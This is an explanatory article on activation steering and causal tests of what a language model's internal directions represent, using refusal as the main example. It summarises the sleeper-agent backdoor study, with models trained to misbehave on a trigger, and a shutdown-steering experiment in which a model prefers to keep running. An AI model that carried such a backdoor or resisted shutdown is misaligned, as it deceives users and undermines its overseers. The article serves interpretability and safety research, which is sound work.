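# Activation Steering as a Causal Test: What Changes in Refusals Show About a Model's Internal Features

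## Features, directions and steering

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs. A researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations at some point in the computation and compares the resulting text with what the model writes without the addition. Developers use the method to control models, but researchers can also use it to test what a model represents. For example, a researcher who suspects that a model represents whether a request is harmful, or whether the conversation is a test, can find a vector that seems to carry this information, add it, and count how often the model now refuses to answer. A change in the count looks like evidence that the model represents the feature and acts on it. The strength of this evidence depends on what the vector contains and what else the addition disturbs, and judging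 either requires some understanding of how a model computes.

### Layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In GPT-2-XL, which was used in some early steering experiments, an activation has 1,600 numbers.

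A layer does not replace the activation it receives. It computes an update and adds the update on. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, one layer does roughly this:

h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention update + MLP update

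The attention update carries information from one token to another, for instance from the name of a chemical early in a request to the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each token's activation separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

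Steering is possible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. A researcher can add a vector to the stream in the same way, and every later layer then computes with the sum.

### Directions and how to find them

A single entry in an activation seldom represents a single concept. Barez and colleagues describe how individual neurons often respond to several concepts with no obvious connection. The linear representation hypothesis therefore treats features as directions, which are particular combinations of many entries. On this view, the projection of an activation onto a feature's direction measures how strongly the feature is present. A strong version of the hypothesis holds that every concept has such a direction, and a weak version holds that only some do. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one,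 and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings. They also warn that a direction that moves a model towards refusal may not be the only way the model represents refusal, or may capture only part of that representation.

One definition of a feature requires that it influence behaviour. A causal test is meant to determine whether it does, so it is safer to define a feature as any property that activations encode and to test separately whether the model uses it.

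The commonest way to estimate a direction is to collect activations from two sets of examples, average each set and subtract:

v = mean(with the feature) − mean(without)

A toy model with two numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (5, 3) and (3, 1), and two harmless ones produce (2, −1) and (0, −3). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, −2), so their difference is v = (3, 4). This vector has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25. An activation's projection onto v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by 5. The average harmful request has a projection of (3×4 + 4×2)/5 = 4, and the average harmless request has one of −1.

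Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, where a is the strength:

h' = h + a v

Take a new, harmless request with the activation h = (1, 0).

| Strength a | Activation h' | Projection on v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 2) | 3.1 |
| 1 | (4, 4) | 5.6 |
| 2 | (7, 8) | 10.6 |

At strength 0.5, the harmless request has moved most of the way to the harmful average of 4. At strength 1, it has passed both harmful examples, the larger of which projects to 5.4, and at strength 2 it lies far outside the range of the four original requests. The part of the activation at right angles to v does not change. A negative strength would move the activation the opposite way.

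This calculation does not guarantee that v represents harmfulness. If the second entry tracked the length of a request, and the harmful examples were longer, then (3, 4) would reflect length more than harm. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied this risk using artificial activations with a known feature direction. The difference of means was close to the true direction when the gap between the two groups was large relative to the scatter within each. The ratio of gap to scatter had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the accuracy of the recovered direction. In six real models and 38 datasets, the same ratio also predicted how strongly steering shifted the models' multiple-choice answers (correlation 0.76). In a real model, however, nobody knows the true direction, and an unintended factor that separates the groups as cleanly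 as the intended one would give an equally high ratio.

Activation steering is popular, but it is not fully settled why adding such a vector produces coherent changes in text. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) call the precise reason unclear and point to an older finding that, in word vectors, the step from "queen" to "king" is about the same as the step from "woman" to "man".

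### Reading a feature is not using it

Before steering, researchers usually check that the feature can be detected from the model's activations. They train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether the feature is present. In the toy model, a probe that labels a request "harmful" when the projection on v exceeds 1.5 classifies all four requests correctly.

A high probe score can mislead in two ways. The older worry is that the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) ran the classic test of this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict the tags. Because the random tags have no linguistic content, a probe can succeed only by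 memorising which word got which tag. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on real parts of speech and 92.8 on random tags. A linear probe scored 97.2 on the real task but only 71.2 on the random one. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the real and random scores selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer and 26.0 for the linear probe, so the linear probe's success is much stronger evidence about the activations.

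*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that a baseline is needed but objected to this one, because a task in which "love" always gets the same tag hardly resembles natural language. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) still used a similar baseline. It shuffled the real labels among internal states from the same position in a model's written reasoning, and probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled ones in all 50 cases in the main analysis.

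The other problem, which selectivity does not address, is that an activation can contain information that no later layer uses. Barez and colleagues mention leftovers from earlier processing as one source of such information. They also describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave only when a trigger, such as a certain year, appears in the prompt. The experimenters asked whether the model was doing something dangerous and took the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers. Projections onto that direction distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 99 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. But MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this result to the two groups of activations being so far apart that many other directions would have separated them too. A direction that separates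 the prompts this well may therefore play no part in producing the bad behaviour.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) reports a small experiment in which detecting prompts about shutdown worked much better than steering the model's answers to them. On new scenarios, a detector found 75 per cent of the prompts about shutting a process down, and 90 per cent of the prompts it flagged were correctly identified. Steering changed the answer from "keep running" to "stop" in only two of the 96 new shutdown scenarios, and in each of those under only one of the two orders in which the options appeared. The comparison is loose because the steering vector was calculated differently from the detector, and the procedure deliberately left alone every answer that already accepted shutdown.

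To learn whether a model uses a feature, then, someone has to change the feature and watch the behaviour.

### What a refusal is

A model refuses when it declines to do what the user asked. The wording of a response is an imperfect guide to this, since models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway, or say they will help and then don't. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore classify responses by whether they deliver the requested output in full, in part or not at all. They then sort the failures to comply by whether the response gives no reason or cites a lack of ability or knowledge, the provider's rules, or the wrongness of the request. On 200 harmful prompts, most of the 16 models tested favoured the moral reason. However, a stated reason is also generated text, and it need not match what caused the refusal inside the model.

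The cause of a refusal matters in a steering experiment. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) divides refusals into "should not" and "cannot". Safety refusals are in the "should not" group, as when the user asks for help with something harmful or for a stranger's private data. Knowledge refusals are in the "cannot" group, as when the user asks about an event later than the model's training data or a person who does not exist. Refusals on instruction began with system messages, which are the standing instructions a company gives a model before users reach it. A model told to discuss only cooking will refuse a harmless question about tax that it could easily answer. *Cannot or Should Not?* found few examples of this kind because public datasets rarely include system messages.

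All three can open with the same apology, so a count of refusals mixes them unless the experimenter separates them. They may also share internal mechanisms. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. One prompt in a set might ask for the phone number of an invented person and another for that of a real private individual, and each had a near-identical partner that a model should answer. Subtracting the partners' activations gave one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models. That is a large overlap, but Son and colleagues measured it at the layer where the directions agreed most, and they kept only prompts on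 which all six models behaved as intended.

The overlap was also uneven. A probe trained to distinguish safety refusals from their paired prompts classified the knowledge prompts with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86. When the probe was trained on the knowledge prompts and tested on the safety prompts, accuracy was only slightly above chance, at 0.58 to 0.63. A vector built from one kind of refusal may therefore capture much of the other, and how much depends on which kind the researcher used to build it.

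### How steering began

Steering in its present form dates from 2023, but related methods are older. By 2016 researchers could make faces in generated images smile by moving along a direction, and in the early 2020s others steered language models with classifiers or searched for a separate vector for each target sentence. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, removed the need for a search. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added the result while the model continued a new prompt. The steered model continued "I hate you because" with expressions of love. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's texts that mentioned weddings from about 2 per cent to over 90 per cent. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2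 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise, and added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. (The 2024 proceedings version gives the first author's name as Rimsky, and most later work cites it that way.) Refusal was one of the seven behaviours they tested. In the larger of their two chat models, adding the refusal vector raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.86 on 50 multiple-choice questions. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues published the refusal experiment that most later work builds on.

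Those first refusal figures were probabilities of an answer letter, "A" or "B", which can mislead because steering may favour a letter regardless of its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built directions from questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". With that lettering, steering raised the intended answer by 4.63 relative to its opposite on their log-likelihood scale. They then swapped the letters for "taboo" and "expected" and added the same vectors again. The intended meaning now gained only 0.02, while the letters that used to express it still gained 3.19, so the vectors had mostly been favouring letters. On another dataset, about the morality of everyday actions, the effect did follow the meaning. Testing only one lettering would not have revealed this difference between the datasets.

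Free-text refusals avoid the problem with letters but introduce another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different forms of refusal have geometrically distinct directions, but that adding any of them has much the same effect of making the model refuse more. If several different vectors all raise the refusal rate, a researcher cannot tell from the increase alone which feature a given vector carries. And a vector that leaves the rate unchanged might still carry a feature that the model represents and uses for other purposes.

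## What a steering result can and cannot prove

After a successful steering experiment, researchers often say that the model "represents" or "has" the feature. This can mean at least five things, which need different evidence. Suppose a researcher has estimated a direction v from harmful and harmless requests and labelled it "harmfulness".

The most modest claim is that the feature is readable, so that someone with access to the activations can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Influence is the claim that adding v can change whether the model refuses. Mediation is the claim that, in the model's ordinary refusals, a harmful request raises the projection on v, which then leads to the refusal. The claim about meaning is that v carries harmfulness, as labeled, rather than something that often accompanies it, such as a hostile tone. Uniqueness is the claim that nothing else in the model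 carries the feature.

| Claim | Experiment that would support it | Experiment that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Readability: activations contain the feature | A probe predicts the feature on new prompts and clearly beats a probe trained on shuffled labels | Several kinds of probe do no better than chance on new prompts |
| Influence: adding the direction can move refusals | The refusal rate changes when the researcher adds the direction, on the same prompts | The rate stays put at several strengths and layers, in a set-up that detects other changes |
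| Mediation: ordinary refusals pass through the direction | Projections rise on requests the model ordinarily refuses, and exchanging projections between real refused and answered requests changes the outcome | Exchanging projections between real requests changes nothing, whichever way the exchange goes |
| Meaning: the direction carries the concept in its label | The projection follows the concept on prompts where the concept and its usual companions vary separately | The projection follows a companion, such as tone or length, when the two come apart |
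| Uniqueness: the direction is the only carrier | Removing the direction removes every trace and effect of the feature, and a wide search finds no other carrier | A second direction at right angles to it also carries the feature |

A result can settle one row and leave the others open. For example, a direction may mediate refusals even though its label is wrong, and a direction that does represent the labelled concept may have no influence on refusals. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of neural networks with the experiments behind them, and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. The figure is approximate because language models did most of the classifying, and some authors may use a verb like "encodes" without meaning anything causal.

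### The steering effect

The quantity that a steering experiment measures directly is a difference:

steering effect = refusal rate with the addition − refusal rate without it, on the same prompts

Suppose a model normally refuses 4 of 100 harmless requests, and refuses 61 of them when a researcher adds the steering vector v. The steering effect is 57 percentage points. If the steered run used different prompts, more of them might sound dangerous despite being harmless, and part of the increase in refusals would then come from the change in prompts instead of v.

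The effect is an average, so it can hide changes in opposite directions. A rise of 57 points could mean that 57 answers became refusals, or that 60 answers became refusals while three of the original four refusals became answers. Comparing the two runs prompt by prompt shows which happened. The result is also specific to the direction, layer, strength and prompts tested, so "the effect of v" is always shorthand for the effect of v at that layer and strength, on those prompts.

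This difference is causal evidence because the researcher sets the projection. In an observational study, the researcher only records projections and notes that refused requests have higher ones. That pattern can arise even if v has no influence on refusals. For example, the mention of a weapon might raise the projection on v and separately trigger refusal. A high projection would then predict refusal well across ordinary prompts, but adding v on a request about gardening would not make the model refuse. Adding v separates the projection from the mention of a weapon, because the projection then depends on the researcher's choice as well as the prompt.

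Joshi and colleagues explain this distinction with a three-level scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, using refusal as their running example. An observed correlation supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer. An intervention supports the claim that changing the layer's activations changes refusals under the conditions tested. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as that the model answered a particular request but would have refused it if its activation had been different in a specified way. None of the three shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment in which Elazar and colleagues found that how accurately a probe could read a property was unrelated to how much the property mattered for the model's task. A high probe score therefore does not indicate which features are worth steering.

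### Sufficiency and necessity

In a given context, a feature is sufficient for refusal if adding it makes the model refuse, and necessary if removing it stops a refusal that would otherwise have occurred. The context includes the prompt and everything else active in the model at the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, includes a similar restriction in its definition of a circuit as a small set of internal variables whose values suffice to reproduce a behaviour "under specified interventions".

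A causal claim also needs to specify the outcome that was measured. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tested sufficiency by injecting features into neutral inputs and necessity by removing them from inputs where the relation was already present. Both tests measured the change in a probe's output, so the paper makes no causal claim about the tokens the model predicts. A feature that is sufficient to change a probe's output may have no effect on refusals.

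Two toy models show how much the results of adding a signal and removing it can differ. Each model has two internal signals, A and B, each either active or inactive.

In the OR model, either signal is enough to cause a refusal. For example, in a cooking company's assistant, A could be active when a request is harmful and B when a request has nothing to do with food.

In the AND model, the model refuses only when both signals are active. For example, A might be active when the topic is dangerous and B when the user wants instructions. The model would then answer a history question about explosives and give instructions for making soup, but refuse to give instructions for making explosives.

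| Active before the intervention | Intervention | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Add A | Answer becomes refusal | Still answers |
| Only B | Add A | Still refuses | Answer becomes refusal |
| Both | Remove A | Still refuses | Refusal becomes answer |
| Only A | Remove A | Refusal becomes answer | Still answers |

If a researcher tests the OR model only by removing A from requests that are both harmful and off topic, the model still refuses because of B, so A looks irrelevant. If a researcher tests the AND model only by adding A to small talk, where nobody wants instructions, the model still doesn't refuse. A again looks irrelevant, although this model never refuses without it.

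The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of intervention. Suppose A is inactive in all of 100 prompts and B is active in 50. In the OR model, adding A raises the refusal rate from 50 to 100 per cent. In the AND model, adding A raises it from zero to 50 per cent. The steering effect is 50 percentage points in both, but the newly refused prompts are those without B in the OR model and those with B in the AND model. Reporting only the size of the effect would therefore not distinguish the two mechanisms.

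Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the same pair of models to explain activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda note that AND structures can arise where one component depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where components work in parallel.

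Some of a model's parallel components are backups. When researchers disabled the attention heads (the units that carry information between tokens) that normally did a task, other heads took over part of it. In one study, the backup heads made up about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. The remaining 30 per cent was still visible in a graded measure, such as the difference between the model's scores for two possible answers. A count of refusals is coarser and could miss this loss if the model still refused every time.

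Real features also vary in strength, and adding enough of one feature can make an AND model behave like an OR model. Suppose A and B each range from 0 to 1 on ordinary prompts, and the model refuses when A + B reaches 1.5. A alone then never triggers a refusal on ordinary prompts. A researcher who raises A to 2 will get refusals even when B is zero and may conclude that A is sufficient, but that is true only at levels of A that ordinary prompts never produce.

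### From influence to mediation

For v to mediate ordinary refusals, a harmful request must raise the projection on v, and the higher projection must make the model refuse. Adding v tests only the second step, because the researcher raises the projection instead of the request. If the model then refuses, the result directly supports the claim that the projection influences refusal, but it doesn't show whether any real request triggers refusal this way.

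Joshi and colleagues argue that if adding a steering vector v reliably shifts a model towards refusal, the experiment identifies a "control handle", but it takes further evidence to show that the model's own computation uses v. A model in which v mediates refusals and a model in which v is only a handle can respond identically to every addition of v, so telling them apart requires a different kind of test. They compare the problem to distinguishing a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one, since the two look and weigh the same and only a magnet reveals the difference.

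An easy check is to compare projections onto v across ordinary requests, without steering. If v mediates refusals, the projection should be higher on requests the model refuses than on similar requests it answers, and it should naturally reach levels high enough to affect refusals. In the two-number example from the first section, the harmful requests had projections of 2.6 and 5.4, while steering at strength 2 pushed a harmless request to 10.6. Suppose the model refuses both harmful requests but starts refusing harmless ones only when their projection reaches about 10. Then v alone cannot account for the ordinary refusals, and something else about the harmful requests must contribute. This check is still observational, though, so as in the weapon example, the projection may rise on refused requests without contributing to the refusal.

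Patching in values from real inputs deals with both problems at once. The researcher runs a harmful request, records its projection on v, and then runs a harmless request with its own projection replaced by the recorded one:

h' = h + (p(harmful) − p(harmless)) × v / length of v

For the harmless request with activation (1, 0) the projection is 0.6, and for the harmful request with activation (5, 3) it is 5.4. The difference is 4.8, and since v = (3, 4) has length 5, the patched activation is (1, 0) + 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.88, 3.84). Its projection on v is exactly 5.4. The formula is ordinary steering, except that a real request now fixes the size of the push and the researcher cannot keep raising the strength until something happens. If the model refuses, then a level of v that a real harmful request produced was enough to cause the refusal in this context. (The patched activation as a whole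 may still be one that no prompt produces, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a patch along a single direction can work through a pathway that is normally dormant.)

A patch that replaces the whole activation can have a very different effect from steering. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compared the two on 42 causal questions whose correct answers go against common sense, all of which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got wrong when it had to say yes or no. Patching in activations from commonsense questions that the model had answered correctly flipped more than half of the wrong answers. Adding the average difference instead, which is equivalent to adding a steering vector, had only a small fraction of this effect. The paper takes the gap as a sign that the activations carry information specific to each question, beyond any one shared direction. A researcher with only the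 steering result would have underestimated how much the activations at that point could change the model's answers.

Whole-activation patching also has a weakness, because it copies everything the activation contains. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component at a late layer has already received the results of all the earlier ones, so patching it can restore a behaviour even if important computation happened earlier. The patch in *Causal Tongue-Tie* was at layer 27, at the end of a 28-layer model, where the activation may already contain a decision to say "yes" or "no". In a refusal experiment, a successful late patch might likewise transfer the model's decision about a request and reveal little about the feature that led to it.

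Combining removal with patching gives a rough measure of mediation. Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of a set of harmful requests and 5 per cent of closely matched harmless ones, a gap of 85 points. Giving each harmless request the projection of its harmful counterpart raises refusals from 5 to 35 per cent, so the projection can produce 30 of the 85 points by itself. Giving each harmful request the projection of its harmless counterpart lowers refusals from 90 to 50 per cent, so 40 points depend on the projection. The two figures can differ. If a backup signal also triggers refusals, the removal figure is smaller, as in the OR model. If refusal also requires a second signal that harmless requests lack, the addition figure is smaller, as in the AND model. Comparing the two figures therefore gives a hint about which structure the model has, which neither figure could give alone.

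Even a large figure in both directions leaves open whether harmfulness reaches refusal through v or reaches it directly, while v receives the same signal and only boosts it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the second arrangement amplification and warn that ordinary patching cannot distinguish it from the first, mediation. Path patching can, because it lets a change reach only one chosen component at a time. If the harmfulness signal still affects refusal when the researcher blocks every route through v, a direct connection exists.

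Researchers disagree about how strong a conclusion removing a feature supports. Heimersheim and Nanda treat removal as the test of necessity. Joshi and colleagues recommend Heimersheim and Nanda's approach as a practical step, but class necessity as a counterfactual claim that needs a model of what stays fixed when the feature is absent. The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, because a researcher can run a language model twice on the same prompt with the same random choices and see both outcomes for one case, which is impossible with a patient in a drug trial. The open question is what the model "without the feature" should look like. Researchers can set part of an activation to zero, but Heimersheim and Nanda observe that zero has no special meaning for a model, and they generally prefer values from a matched prompt. Each choice defines a different counterfactual, so a claim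 of necessity is unclear unless that choice is clear.

### Adding against removing

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) argue for addition over removal, even though addition leaves many questions unanswered. They studied how Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its default Assistant character and the personas it plays on request, such as a janitor or a talking dog. To find features, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

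Danilov and colleagues give two reasons why removing a single autoencoder feature can fail to reveal its role. The autoencoder may split one underlying feature across several dictionary entries, so the remaining entries still represent it when one is removed. The model may also hold the same information at several tokens and reconstruct at one position what the researcher removed at another. In a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they already knew was connected to it. Steering avoids this problem because it adds a signal, and a strong enough signal has a visible effect even when other features or positions carry the same information.

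This argument is correct for the OR model. When several carriers are redundant, removing one gives a false negative, but adding one does not. However, the argument supports only the claim that the added feature can influence refusal. If ordinary requests always trigger refusal through B and never through A, adding A still produces a refusal. Redundancy explains why removal failed to detect a cause, but it does not show that the added feature causes the model to refuse ordinary requests.

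One of Danilov and colleagues' results can be explained in two ways. Adding one group of features moved the model towards its personas, and subtracting them moved it back towards the Assistant. Some of these features were active almost exclusively when the model wrote stories. They were nearly inactive in conversations with a persona, yet steering them in those conversations still shifted the model's internal state along the line between Assistant and persona. Danilov and colleagues suggest that stories and personas may share part of the same mechanism. The added features may instead have produced the persona behaviour through a mechanism that ordinary persona conversations do not use. Steering cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both predict the measured shift.

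They describe steering as an intervention that takes the model outside its usual range of activations, and they caution readers against treating the paper's best-known features as necessary, sufficient or exhaustive. They also tried steering with random directions. At the earliest of the three layers, 36 of the 50 had effects consistent enough to pass the test they had used to select features. No random direction at any layer brought out the Assistant the way some selected features did, so the content of an effect was better evidence than its presence.

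Joshi and colleagues warn that a steering vector may exploit a shortcut instead of the computation that normally produces the behaviour. Removing components one at a time can also mislead, because if two components are redundant, the refusal stops only when both are removed. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend changing many components at once to confirm a proposed mechanism, and the same approach can reveal redundancy. However, the researcher must have found all the redundant components, and the more of the model an experiment changes, the harder it is to tell whether the result comes from removing those components or from general damage to the model.

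### The label and the only carrier

Even complete evidence of mediation would not establish what v represents. A direction may reflect any property that separates the contrasted examples, as the example of request length showed, so Joshi and colleagues tie a label to the set of examples behind it. If the harmful requests in that set were also ruder, researchers can use a second set that separates the two properties, such as polite harmful requests and rude harmless ones, and check whether the projection tracks harmfulness or rudeness. An increase in refusals cannot replace this check, because overlapping directions with different labels can all increase refusals.

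Uniqueness is the hardest of the five claims to support, because a search covers only the carriers that someone thought to look for. Showing that a carrier is necessary doesn't show that it is unique. In the AND model, removing either A or B stops every refusal, so both are necessary and neither is unique. Steering research also provides some evidence against single carriers. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that quite different vectors can have nearly the same measured effect on a model's text. Joshi and colleagues add that a concept may occupy several dimensions, so different datasets can yield different directions for it.

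Many questions can be answered without showing that v is the only carrier of harmfulness. For example, one working carrier is enough to show that a model's refusals depend on its representation of harmfulness. But an argument from absence requires v to be the only carrier. A low projection on v does not prove that the model failed to represent a request as harmful if a second carrier could be active at the same time.

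## How the test is run and how refusals are counted

Chat software wraps a harmless request such as "How long should I boil an egg?" in a template that marks where the user's turn begins and ends and adds a few tokens to open the model's turn. The model processes this prompt in one pass, and the activation at the last template token determines how the answer begins. The model then writes until it finishes or reaches a length limit, and a person, a phrase list or another model classifies the text as a refusal or not. A steering experiment repeats this process with a vector added to the activations at a chosen layer, set of tokens and strength. The same vector can give very different refusal rates depending on those choices and on how refusals are counted.

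### Layer and strength

If researchers add a vector at an early layer, the many later layers can develop it into a coherent change in the answer, but they can also distort or cancel it. A vector added near the end may only raise the probability of words like "sorry", because little computation remains for it to influence. Researchers therefore often steer at a middle layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, used a layer in the middle of the range where its probe was most accurate, which left half the network to act on the vector.

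Many researchers try several layers and keep the best. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tried nine layers and four strengths, or 36 combinations, for each model and behaviour. They used 50 prompts to pick the combination with the strongest effect among those that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's normal score on a test of general ability, and they left those prompts out of the final results. If they had reported results on the same prompts, the chosen combination would have looked better than it is, because the best of 36 results is partly due to luck.

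How far a given strength moves an activation depends on the length of the steering vector. In the two-number example, v = (3, 4) has length 5, so strength 1 moves an activation by 5. If the researcher first shrinks v to length 1, as many do, strength 1 moves it by 1. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, left the vector unscaled, so their strength of 1 adds the whole average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests. Zhu and Zhu's strength of 1 adds a vector as long as an average activation at the same layer.

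Stronger steering usually damages the text more, and it can also push activations outside the range that ordinary prompts produce. Cheng and colleagues measured the damage with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Steering raised the perplexity of Google's Gemma 2 2B on a general collection of text from 12.84 to 17.63. In experiments by Son and colleagues, adding refusal directions increased refusals most in the Llama models, less in Qwen and least in Gemma.

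### Which tokens to steer

A researcher can add the vector to every prompt token, only the last prompt token, every generated token, or all prompt and generated tokens. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) tested all four options. The maximum strength was 3 for all tokens and 5 for all prompt tokens. For only the last prompt token or only generated tokens, it was 50 in a Gemma model and 80 in a Llama model.

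The way attention works explains part of this gap. An attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token so far. The match between the query and each key gives that token an attention score, and the head outputs the average of the values, weighted by the scores. If a researcher steers only one of several tokens, the head picks up less of the vector. Zhu and Zhu derive the strength that makes up for this:

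strength on one token = strength on all × (total score of all steered tokens / score of that one token)

Suppose a researcher steers four tokens at strength 1, and a later attention head gives them scores of 0.02, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.20, which add up to 0.40. To change the head's output at one later token by the same amount, the researcher would need a strength of 0.40/0.20 = 2 if steering only the last of the four, or 0.40/0.02 = 20 if steering only the first. The match is exact only if steering leaves the scores unchanged. Even then, the refusal rate could differ, because the match covers only one head's output at one token.

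When steering is applied to every generated token, the additions can build up over a long answer. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reduces the steering strength as the answer goes on because constant steering tends to make the text repetitive. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers only a random fraction of the tokens, which weakens the effect somewhat but makes the text more fluent.

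### How one altered token changes the rest

Steering a single token can change the whole answer because the model generates each new token based on the text so far, including its own output. In one example, Zhu and Zhu gave OLMo 3 7B a harmful request and steered only the last prompt token. The model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering.

This effect can be large. Suppose the unsteered model begins 2 per cent of its answers to harmless requests with "Sorry", and steering the last prompt token raises this to 90 per cent. If the model completes the refusal in 95 per cent of the answers that begin with "Sorry" and never refuses otherwise, the refusal rate rises from 1.9 to 85.5 per cent, although the vector directly changed the choice of only one word. Any other intervention that made "Sorry" equally likely and left the rest of the computation unchanged would give the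 same refusal rate, whatever feature its vector represented.

When a researcher steers many tokens, the vector can affect a late word in the refusal in three ways, and a refusal rate combines them all. The researcher may be adding the vector at that token. Attention may bring in cached keys and values that steering altered at earlier tokens. Or the words already generated under steering may make a refusal the natural continuation.

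One way to separate them is to replay a finished answer. *VERS* (2026) did this with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. It steered them only at paragraph breaks, about 3 to 5 per cent of all tokens. It then ran 789 finished answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice, once with the vector at the same breaks and once without it. The words were identical in both runs, so any difference at the unsteered tokens had to come through the cache. That difference was very small. The cache can matter more in other set-ups. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes only the cached keys and values, once, after the model has processed the prompt, and this still guides the text that follows.

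Zhu and Zhu did not run such a replay. They say their experiments cannot distinguish a lasting change in the model's internal state from an effect carried by the generated words. For refusals, a researcher could feed the steered answer to the unsteered model word by word and check at each point whether that model would continue the refusal.

Researchers can also measure the effect before the model generates any text. When choosing their vectors, Cheng and colleagues added up the probabilities of tokens that often begin a refusal, such as "I", and computed log(P / (1 − P)) from the total P. This score is zero when P is one half and rises as these tokens become more likely. It uses only the probabilities for the first token, so earlier words of the answer cannot affect it. However, a high score does not always mean a refusal, because "I" can also begin "I'd be happy to help".

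### Steering the prompt or the answer

Steering only the prompt tests whether changing the model's representation of the request is enough to change the answer, which the model then writes without steering. This suits a feature like harmfulness, which is a property of the request. If the researcher steers only the request tokens and not the template tokens, a refusal shows that the change affected how the model processed the template tokens or the answer.

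Unlike steering the prompt, steering only during generation leaves the model's processing of the request unchanged, so it can show that a direction influences the answer after that processing. If a vector labelled "harmfulness" worked only when applied during generation, it might be acting more on the writing of a refusal than on the assessment of the request. Researchers should state whether "generation" includes the last prompt token, because the activation there determines the first word of the answer.

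*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compared steering the prompt with steering generated tokens, aiming to make a model act on its own instead of asking the user. At strength 2, steering only the prompt reduced asking by 0.64 standard deviations, steering all tokens reduced it by 0.76, and steering only generated tokens reduced it by 0.20, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that whether the model asks or acts is determined while it processes the prompt. But it tested generation-only steering at just two strengths, 1 and 2, and other experiments have used far higher strengths for generated tokens than for whole prompts, though in different units. The model also carries information forward in a recurrent state, a running summary that standard transformers don't have, so the result may not apply to them.

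Steering can still change refusals when it starts after the prompt. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) steered three models only during generation, and their best vectors made Gemma-2-9B-IT refuse more than 60 per cent of a set of ordinary questions.

### How the vector reaches the output

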